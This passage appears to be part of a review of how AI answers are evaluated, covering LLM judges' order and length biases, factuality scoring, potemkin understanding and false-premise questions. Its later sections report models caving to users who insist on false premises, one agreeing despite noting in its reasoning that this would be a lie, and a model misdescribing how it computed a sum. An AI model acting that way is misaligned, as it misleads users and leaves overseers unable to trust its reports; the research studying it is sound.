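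The judges rarely recognised ties. When annotators had called two answers equally good, the best judge agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Most of the other errors the researchers examined occurred because the judge failed to identify the key points or did not mark an answer down for irrelevant or incorrect material. Metrics also disagreed with one another, sometimes more than chance would produce, so a developer could change which system ranks higher by changing the metric.

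Judges often look more accurate on other tests. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges repeat expert comparisons from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat prompts. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

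A judge with 85% agreement with experts had a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement on an evenly balanced choice between two answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, which probably explains much of the rest. Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges pick objectively correct answers.

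### Testing a judge for irrelevant influences

A judge's verdict should not depend on which answer comes first. The usual test is to swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Jahan and colleagues found that swapping changed their judges' accuracy by two points or less, but many verdicts could still have changed if the newly correct ones offset the newly wrong ones. The evaluator therefore needs to count the changed verdicts.

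Some verdicts also change when a judge receives exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract these chance changes:

effect of the swap = share of verdicts changed by swapping − share changed by repeating the prompt

If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when the answers are shown in swapped order and 3% when they are shown again in the same order, the order accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points.

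A judge can be consistent and still be biased, since one that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B still scored above 0.95 for agreement with itself on repeated runs.

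Newer judges are generally less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that five language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers were swapped. But Norman and colleagues measured a difference of 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so developers still need to test the judge they plan to use, including any cheaper alternative. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict, at about a thirty-seventh of the cost, and all eight were sensitive to order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical model of this kind from 99% to 42%.

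Length is harder to test than order because a longer answer may be better. When GPT-4o disagreed with people in Jahan and colleagues' study, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Neither study separated padding from useful detail, because both used answers as written.

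*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by editing the answers. One test adds filler, which makes an answer longer without improving it. Three judges favoured the padded version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The other test cuts an answer short, which removes real content, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. An evaluator needs both tests because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on the second.

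A judge biased toward padding will make more mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and one biased against it will make more when the better answer is padded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore pad each answer in turn.

Small edits that preserve the meaning can also change a verdict. Jahan and colleagues found that replacing important words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3% of its original value, while misspelling them reduced it by about 11%. The synonym test is fairer because human readers might also think less of a misspelt answer.

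A common remedy for a judge's sensitivity to order is to ask it about each pair in both orders, but this can make the judge less accurate. *Judging the Judges* reports that doing so lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

An evaluator can also check each fact in an answer separately. In the method that *FActScore* (2023) introduced, a language model splits the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information. For each claim, the software looks for relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is called factual precision:

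precision = supported claims / all claims

Splitting answers into claims works well on simple factual text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the answer it came from, and the model had missed three other claims.

Explanations are harder to evaluate because they depend on the connections between facts. Suppose an answer says that bread becomes firm because its starch crystallises. If the model splits this into "bread becomes firm" and "starch crystallises", both claims can pass without anyone checking whether one causes the other. The method also assumes, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The second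 assumption is usually wrong for explanations, because one or two claims matter far more than the rest.

Like a reward for grounding alone, precision can favour answers that say little, as *FActScore* itself warns. A recall term penalises short answers. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives a common version, in which K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

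F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are three answers to "Why does bread go stale?", with K set to 8. The first is evasive and says only that bread comes from dough and goes stale over time. The second lists eight true facts about the history of baking. The third explains how starch crystallises and makes the crumb firm, even in a sealed bag, but one of its ten claims is unsupported.

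| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| History of baking | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Explanation | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Precision gives the evasive answer a perfect score and ranks it above the explanation. Adding recall corrects this, but the history of baking then ranks first because this version of recall counts every supported claim, even irrelevant ones.

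The last column uses a method from *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), which compares the answer with a list of facts it should include. A model extracts the facts from retrieved documents and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. The software rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them into a weight. As with a rubric, the score is the weight of the facts the answer covers divided by the weight of all the facts on the list.

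Suppose the list for stale bread has two central facts with a weight of 2 each, that starch crystallises and that the crystals make the crumb firm. It also has two minor facts with a weight of 1 each, that bread goes stale even in a sealed bag and that warming softens it. The explanation covers everything except the effect of warming, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The other two answers cover nothing on the list, so they score 0.

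Experiments confirm that precision can miss serious omissions. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then remove the most important piece of information from each answer. On open-ended questions, average precision barely fell, from 83.62% to 83.58%. Replacing the key information with something false lowered it only to 78.84%.

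The researchers then calculated recall for the essential facts alone. On questions with a single answer, such as the number of planets, removing the key information cut recall from 52% to 27%. On open-ended questions, recall fell only from 41% to 30%, partly because it is less clear which facts are essential. Most explanations have more than one essential fact, so they are probably closer to the open-ended questions.

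The list of facts can be a poor standard too. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and found recall between 3% and 11% and precision of 14% or less. Most of the failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them, and some were probably true. Low scores can therefore reflect incomplete documents as well as bad answers.

### Whether explanations serve their readers

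An accurate, complete answer can still be too difficult for the person who asked, or so simple that they learn nothing. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can adapt to its reader. They had GPT-4 generate about 13,400 "why" questions, then asked GPT-4 and three other models to explain each one to people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Human judges evaluated only GPT-4's explanations.

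In one study, GPT-4 answered 400 questions with explanations meant for readers at three different levels. Three people, taking the role of an educator, guessed the level of each explanation. The majority guess matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People most often took GPT-4's explanations to be for high-school readers. For explanations that the researchers found on the web for 40 of the questions, the guesses matched 79% of the time.

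GPT-4's explanations became longer and used rarer words as the level rose. But scores for different levels overlapped heavily on a standard readability formula, mostly falling between high-school and college level, so the changes in style did not produce distinct levels of difficulty.

In the other study, adults with different levels of education judged explanations from a learner's point of view. Physics and psychology graduates made up the most educated groups. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the participant and connected it to something they already knew. If it contained nothing new, the participant got a harder version, and if it didn't connect to what they knew, they got an easier one. Five people in each group answered each of 40 questions.

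The explanations from the web were informative about 20% more often, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, to whom its graduate-level explanation was informative only 19% of the time. This was even though the researchers had used only GPT-4 explanations that people in the first study had placed at the right level.

These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not ask readers what they knew or answer follow-up questions, so they are weak evidence of how well current models adapt. The web explanations had an advantage, since two researchers had searched for each one and agreed on the best. Participants reported whether a concept was new and made sense to them, but nobody tested whether they could remember or use it.

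Some studies from 2026 do test readers. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared students who read a varied set of model-written explanations with students who read generic ones. Both groups got more than 87% of the multiple-choice questions right, which left little room for a difference. On open-ended questions, students with the varied explanations did 7.74% better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

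In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admissions test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also read an explanation by an expert scored 55.5%, and those who read one by a language model scored 72.5%. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who read the language model's explanations reached the right answer only 47.5% of the time, although they rated those explanations 4.40 for clarity and 4.45 for trust, the highest ratings of any group. The study did not test how well people did afterwards without the explanations.

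## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a chat model's good explanation of a concept is often not evidence that the model can use it. When a person explains a concept clearly and correctly, we usually assume that they can also use it. For example, a pupil who says that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can probably recognise a haiku and write one.

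### Why a few questions can test a person

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams work. An exam on haiku can't cover every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

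To make this precise, take all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f gives each piece of text x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

if f is an interpretation that a person could have, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

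In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right must have the concept right. The condition that a person could have the interpretation is essential, as a simplified example shows:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts the 5-7-5 definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mistake a person might make | No | No | Yes |
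| A mistake no person would make | Yes | No | Yes |

Asking for the definition rules out the second row but not the third. If models can have interpretations like the third, they can pass the test and still misuse the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The misunderstandings don't need to match exactly. The tests are still valid if models make only some of the mistakes that people make, but not if models also make mistakes that people don't.

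### What happened when models had to use their definitions

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it completed a poem, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined the concept, and the researchers checked the definition. The model then had to use the concept in three ways:

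- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example fits the concept
- **Generating:** writing an example that also meets some extra requirements
- **Editing:** changing or completing an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it doesn't

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate covers only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Range across models | Wrong answers |
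|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The rate for classifying is double the error rate, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. The calculation is

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) = 2 × (1 − 0.725) = 0.55

A rate of 1 therefore means the model does no better than guessing. Guessing rarely produces a valid poem or game, so the researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing. Because of the doubling, the potemkin rate is higher for classifying than for the other two tasks, even though the models made fewer mistakes when classifying.

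A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results. To undo it, the post halves all three rates. Halving is right for classifying but wrong for the other two, where it turns a true error rate of 40% into 20%.

### Whether models contradict themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it consistently applies a wrong idea of it, or because it applies different ideas at different times. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its own text fitted the concept. Their score was twice the share of contradictions, so that guessing would again score 1.

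The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before it answers, scored 0.03. A low score doesn't show that a model has the concept right, since a model with a consistent but mistaken idea of it would also score low.

The researchers also built an automated test that needs no human grading of the new answers. It starts from questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

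1. The model answers a question, and the software checks the answer.
2. If it is correct, the model writes five related questions and answers them.
3. The model also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In a separate query, the model grades the answers. The test counts a failure when it rejects an answer that it had meant to be correct or accepts one that it had meant to be wrong.

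In one case, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then generated a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then marked that answer wrong.

Whenever a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. The test misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. The average was 0.62, which corresponds to failures in about 31% of judgments.

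That is a lower bound on mistakes, but not all mistakes come from misunderstanding a concept. Arithmetic slips and failures to notice very small errors count too. The models also write their own questions, so a model that writes harder ones could get a worse score. This might help explain why o3-mini scored worse than GPT-4o (0.66 against 0.46), although o3-mini contradicted itself far less in the other test.

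### Whether people show the same gap

The argument depends on a contrast with people, but the experiment had no human participants. The LessWrong post points out that students can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly concede that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times.

Psychologists have also found such gaps in people. Some people with certain clinical profiles can identify what another person believes but have trouble using that belief to predict what the person will do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that ordinary adults can overestimate how well they understand a familiar mechanism, and that they discover how patchy their knowledge is when they have to explain it.

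It is therefore unclear how much larger the gap is in models. Mancoridis and colleagues published examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing one. But they chose the examples to illustrate this point, so they can't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

### Whether a definition is a good enough test

A definition may be too easy to serve as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions about the concept correctly. Adding examples to the test improved the results only modestly. However, ten correct answers are a high bar, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

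More recent evidence also suggests that definitions are a weak test. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (July 2026) tested whether models noticed when the definitions of technical terms had been altered. No model noticed the problem in 69 of the altered definitions. One definition concerned spare components that stay switched off until a main component fails. The altered version said only that they stay off "until a failure occurs", and a model supplied the missing detail itself. The judges in rubric training made the same kind of mistake when they gave credit for a step an answer had left out.

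Some of these omissions are small enough for a person to overlook. Still, in 78 cases both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one other model rejected, sometimes after mentioning the problem in their reasoning and dismissing it. A model that accepts both a correct definition and a faulty one has not shown that it has a single, correct interpretation of the term.

### Whether the tasks were simply harder

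Writing an example usually takes more skill than reciting a definition. If the potemkin rates mainly reflected a poor grasp of certain concepts, models should do badly on those concepts in every task. Averaging the seven models' published rates within each domain gives a different pattern:

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
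| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and the hardest for generating, while the psychological biases were the reverse. The extra requirements in the generation tasks probably explain much of this. For Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse, a model had to fill in a three-by-three payoff table so that it had a set number of optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. Even a person who understood the idea could easily make a mistake on this task.

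For the biases, classifying meant deciding whether a Reddit poster showed a particular bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Such cases can be debatable, whereas a model asked to write a clear example of a bias can choose an easy case.

The potemkin rates therefore reflect both misunderstanding and the difficulty of the task. Difficulty can't explain everything, though, because finding a word that rhymes with "out" is easy for a model that can tell when two words rhyme. The samples are also small, with only nine generated games per model.

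### Whether newer models still have the gap

The experiments from 2026 test newer models for gaps similar to those the potemkin benchmark measures. None of them repeats the benchmark, so they can't show whether its rates have fallen.

In July 2026, *Scaffolding the Strategist* reported on a business game in which sellers compete through their choice of location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 30% of cases but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better, and in the best of five conditions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time. The paper treats this as closing the gap, but its results also list a gap of 14.8% for that condition. That figure is probably the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy but didn't follow it. The two rates can still be equal if, in as many other cases, the model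 carried out a correct strategy without describing one.

A month later, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. On one kind of problem, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for recognising answers, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower for listing them and Claude Opus scored 0.08 lower. Each model's two scores were nearly equal on only one of the two simpler kinds of problem, and they were far apart on code.

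Step-by-step reasoning might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers had switched it off. Listing every acceptable answer is also harder than checking one, for people as well as models. The results suggest that the gap shrinks as models improve but that its size depends heavily on the task.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

The largest gap appears in a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and how this will affect their behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested three open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. One of its four tests, SimpleToM, consists of very short stories in which a character lacks some information.

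Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model has to answer three questions: does the shopper know the milk is sour, will they buy it or complain, and would buying it be reasonable? The first requires recognising a mental state, and the other two require applying that knowledge.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the recognition questions correctly but only 27.5% of the others. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the lower score suggests a systematic error. In a review of mistakes across the tests, Saxena and colleagues found that models sometimes based their predictions on the facts of the story instead of what the character knew. A model that does this would predict that the shopper complains about the milk, even though it seems fine to the shopper.

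The researchers tried to improve the results with a reminder about the character's mental state, worked examples in the prompt, and a few training updates on answered questions from similar stories.

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| Worked examples | 66.0% | 14.0% | 40.0% |
| Reminder and training | 69.7% | about 34% | 51.7% |

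Most of the improvement came from the reminder, which on its own raised accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, compared with 37.1% for training alone. Together they closed about a third of the overall gap between recognising and applying a concept, but that brought the model only to about the level of guessing. Worked examples made the model better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging it, so improving one way of applying knowledge doesn't necessarily improve another way of applying the same knowledge.

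The gap also varied between models and tests. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another test it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, Qwen2.5-7B was better at applying mental states than at identifying them. Saxena and colleagues did not test larger models, so the 27.5% figure is weak evidence about the leading chat models of late 2026.

### An illusion, unused knowledge or separate abilities

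When a model defines a concept correctly but then misuses it, Mancoridis and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of understanding. That seems reasonable if the model can only define the concept. It fits the rhyme example less well, because GPT-4o could also tell that its own line didn't rhyme.

On another view, the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't always use it. The reminder in the theory of mind study supports this view, because it more than doubled accuracy without changing the model's parameters. However, a reminder may supply a step that the model could not have taken alone. On a test about how mental states change over time, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 22% even when given a correct table of those states. Saxena and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models also lack some of the reasoning ability they need.

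A third view is that explaining and using a concept are separate abilities in a model, and that training doesn't always connect them. In the philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (September 2026) compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude rules, but they must deliver one verdict with nobody in charge. A model's answer likewise comes from many internal mechanisms, some more reliable than others, which can support, duplicate or interfere with one another.

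Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying and then adding the tens. This is a correct explanation of how to add, but it isn't the method the model used.

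Queloz and Beckmann argue that in people, the abilities to explain, predict, correct errors and perform a task usually go together, so one is good evidence of the others. In a model, these abilities may depend on different mechanisms. On this view, GPT-4o had part of what understanding a rhyme scheme involves, but the mechanisms that let it explain the rule and spot a violation did not control what it wrote.

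*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) found that language models can succeed at a task without explaining it correctly, or explain it correctly without succeeding. When models tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them, they often succeeded but gave the wrong reason. Success was 31 percentage points more common than a correct explanation. When they adjusted the settings used to train other models, correct explanations were 30 points more common than success. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have told from the text which failure had occurred.

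Chacón Sartori relates this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. On this account, understanding requires both, and the explanation must be the basis for the action. The experiment supports the claim that a model's ability to explain a concept can differ from its ability to use it. It gives only a rough estimate of the difference, because it covers only two tasks and the 95% confidence interval for the combined 61-point difference runs from 33 to 91 points.

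### What would distinguish these accounts

A wrong answer can have several internal causes, which Queloz and Beckmann think require different remedies:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no reliable mechanism for the task | Researchers find no internal structure that matches the concept | More basic training |
| The mechanism stays inactive | It works when researchers activate it | Better prompts or further training |
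| The mechanism works from the wrong input | Correcting the input corrects the answer | Further training |
| Less reliable mechanisms overrule it | Strengthening it corrects the answer | Further training |
| The model has too little room to work out the answer | Longer reasoning corrects the answer | More reasoning before the answer |

The first row is closest to an illusion of understanding. In the next three, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it properly. To show that explaining a concept and using it are separate abilities, researchers could suppress the mechanism behind one and check whether the other survives. They would need to repeat this for several mechanisms, because a model may be able to perform the same task in more than one way.

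One dispute shows why such evidence matters. Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, trained a small model with other researchers to predict taxi turns in Manhattan. The model did well on ordinary routes but badly when forced to take detours, and they concluded in 2024 that it was very far from having learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the model's internal states and recovered an accurate map. They traced its errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position, which became unreliable on unfamiliar routes.

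In other experiments, researchers have restored an ability by strengthening a mechanism the model already had. In one case, this raised a model's accuracy at balancing brackets from about zero to nearly 100%. That result would be hard to explain if the model had no usable knowledge of how brackets work.

No such evidence settles the potemkin cases. Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that GPT-4o's replies about rhyme can't show whether the right mechanism was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden. Most of their evidence comes from small or older models, and tracing how a leading model writes a long explanation is much harder. Their account can also fit almost any pattern of success and failure until someone examines the model's internal workings.

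How reliably a model uses what it has learned may matter more than the choice of account to someone deciding whether to rely on its answer. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, meaning how reliably those mechanisms control the output. Varied practical tests can show that a model performs unreliably, but they often can't show whether depth or hold is the cause.

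### Whether training on explanations improves use

*InvestPhilBench* (June 2026), a benchmark on applying investors' decision rules, argues that models trained on text will learn to describe a procedure better than they can follow it. It bases this on John Anderson's psychological theory that people need practice to turn a description of a skill into the skill itself. It proposes feedback on each step of the procedure as a remedy but doesn't test this.

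In a limited test, Saxena and colleagues gave each model a few training updates, either on the text of some stories or on the correct answers to questions about them. On questions about what one character thinks another character thinks, training on answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%, while training on the stories didn't change it. For GPT-oss-20B, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 47.3% with answers and fell slightly with stories. Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve with either.

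These results suggest that practice with correct answers helps more than further exposure to text. But the stories were not explanations, and training lasted only a few updates, so the experiment doesn't rule out learning from explanations. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on explanations of a concept and another on an equal amount of solved examples, then have both classify, write and edit new cases. A third copy, trained on explanations and then solved examples, would show whether the explanations make practice more effective.

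## Whether an answer responds to the question or repeats familiar text

The potemkin rates show that a model can explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. This could happen if the explanation only repeated text that appeared many times in the training data.

A model might work out what the user is asking and answer that, or it might write the text that usually appears with words like the user's. For "Why does bread go stale?", either method would produce the same good answer, because the usual text is also correct.

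The predictions differ when a question resembles a familiar one but needs a different answer. Bread goes stale faster in a fridge than on a counter, because starch crystallises fastest just above freezing. Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale even faster in a freezer. The premise is false, because the starch hardly changes once the bread is frozen. A model that responds to the question is likely to point this out, while one that repeats familiar text is likely to explain that cold speeds up crystallisation.

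The same model may repeat stock text on one subject and work out an answer on another. It can also repeat a stock argument in new words, which is much harder to detect than a word-for-word copy.

### A leading system that ignored its documents

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that ranked first on a public leaderboard for ELI5, then showed that this ranking meant little. The system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a language model wrote an answer from the question and the passages.

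To find out whether the model used the retrieved passages, the researchers replaced them with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. The average ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People preferred the answers based on retrieved passages 40% of the time and those based on random paragraphs 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the researchers let the model vary its wording more, people preferred the answers based on retrieved passages 31% of the time and those based on random paragraphs 37% of the time.

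The content of the answers therefore came mostly from the model's parameters. That alone doesn't show whether the model was responding to the question or repeating familiar text, since a person who knows a subject can also answer without looking at the documents. But the training data probably contained paraphrases of most of the questions, which Fan and colleagues' check for similar wording had missed.

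Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked three crowdworkers whether the questions in each pair were paraphrases. By majority vote, 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. The workers' agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance, so the 81% figure is approximate. An automatic paraphrase detector found overlap for 46% of the same questions, but it often missed paraphrases with very different wording.

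The system's ROUGE-L score was about the same whether a question had a paraphrase in training (24.3) or not (24.8). This might mean that the overlap didn't help, but ROUGE-L is a poor way to find out, because text that doesn't answer the question can score well:

| Text compared with the reference answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answers from Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
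| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system with retrieval | 18.5 |
| The answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| RAG, another earlier system with retrieval | 16.1 |

The system's answers scored better than human answers on this measure, but when volunteers compared them with the longest human answers, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

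One of its answers looks very much like familiar text. When asked why almost all boats are white, the system mentioned cost, cleaning and visibility, then said that many boats have an "airbreathing function" that is handy for pirates. It ended with a note that began "Edit: I forgot to mention" and claimed to agree with other answers about visibility. Reddit users often add such notes, but there were no other answers here. The same system wrote the story about the dog and the vacuum cleaner that Xu and colleagues gave to their annotators.

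### Questions with a false premise

Xu and colleagues checked answers from Reddit's ELI5 forum and found that about 10% reject something the question assumes. CREPE, a dataset of questions from the same forum, labels those with false premises. They make up about a quarter of the dataset, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026).

A question might wrongly assume that traffic lights detect waiting cars with weight sensors in the road, when the sensors actually detect metal electromagnetically. A model that repeats familiar text might describe how a weight sensor works, while one that reasons about the question should correct the mistake before explaining the signal.

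In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked several models 100 false-premise questions from CREPE and had a judge check whether the first reply contained the correction. Another language model then played a user who kept insisting on the premise, for up to 25 turns in total. The last column includes the questions a model got wrong in its first reply.

| Model | First reply lacked the correction | Failed within 25 turns |
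|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 92% |
| Olmo3-7b-Instruct | 37% | 90% |

The small Olmo model saw only the ten most recent turns, so its last figure isn't directly comparable. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. Even so, the first replies are hard to reconcile with the idea that leading models simply accept a question's premises and continue from them. They are weaker evidence that the models worked out the correction, because the questions come from a public forum and a model may have learned the correction along with the question.

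The later turns show that a model can accept a false premise even when it has noticed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained the traffic sensors correctly but gave in on turn 12. It wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply didn't include one. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. Someone who saw only the replies might have concluded that these models didn't know the answer.

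*Quantum-Audit* (2026) compares how models answer 350 ordinary explanation questions and 350 false-premise questions about quantum computing. One false premise is that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for problems such as factoring large numbers, can solve every problem in a hard class called NP-complete. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 81.4% of the explanation questions and 64.9% of the false-premise questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7% and 65.7%. The gap of about 15 points suggests that these models examine questions less carefully than their good explanations would suggest, although the false-premise questions may also have been harder.

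How firmly the user states the premise also affects whether a model challenges it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim. In tests from December 2025, reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. Reasoning helped only a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 73.7% of false claims with reasoning and 68.6% without it. But a user who demands a supporting article has asked for one side of the case, so some of these failures may come from following the instruction rather than missing the error.

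A tester can invent a mistake so that a model can't recall a published correction. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev and described by the model-comparison site Arena, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which might have raised its score. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them, possibly because training on solvable problems teaches a model to try to solve whatever it receives.

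A model that rejected every premise would get full marks on a test with only false premises, so a fair test also needs questions whose premises are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) included both kinds in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. When they asked Gemini 3 Flash to check individual premises from questions about cancer, without supporting documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones.

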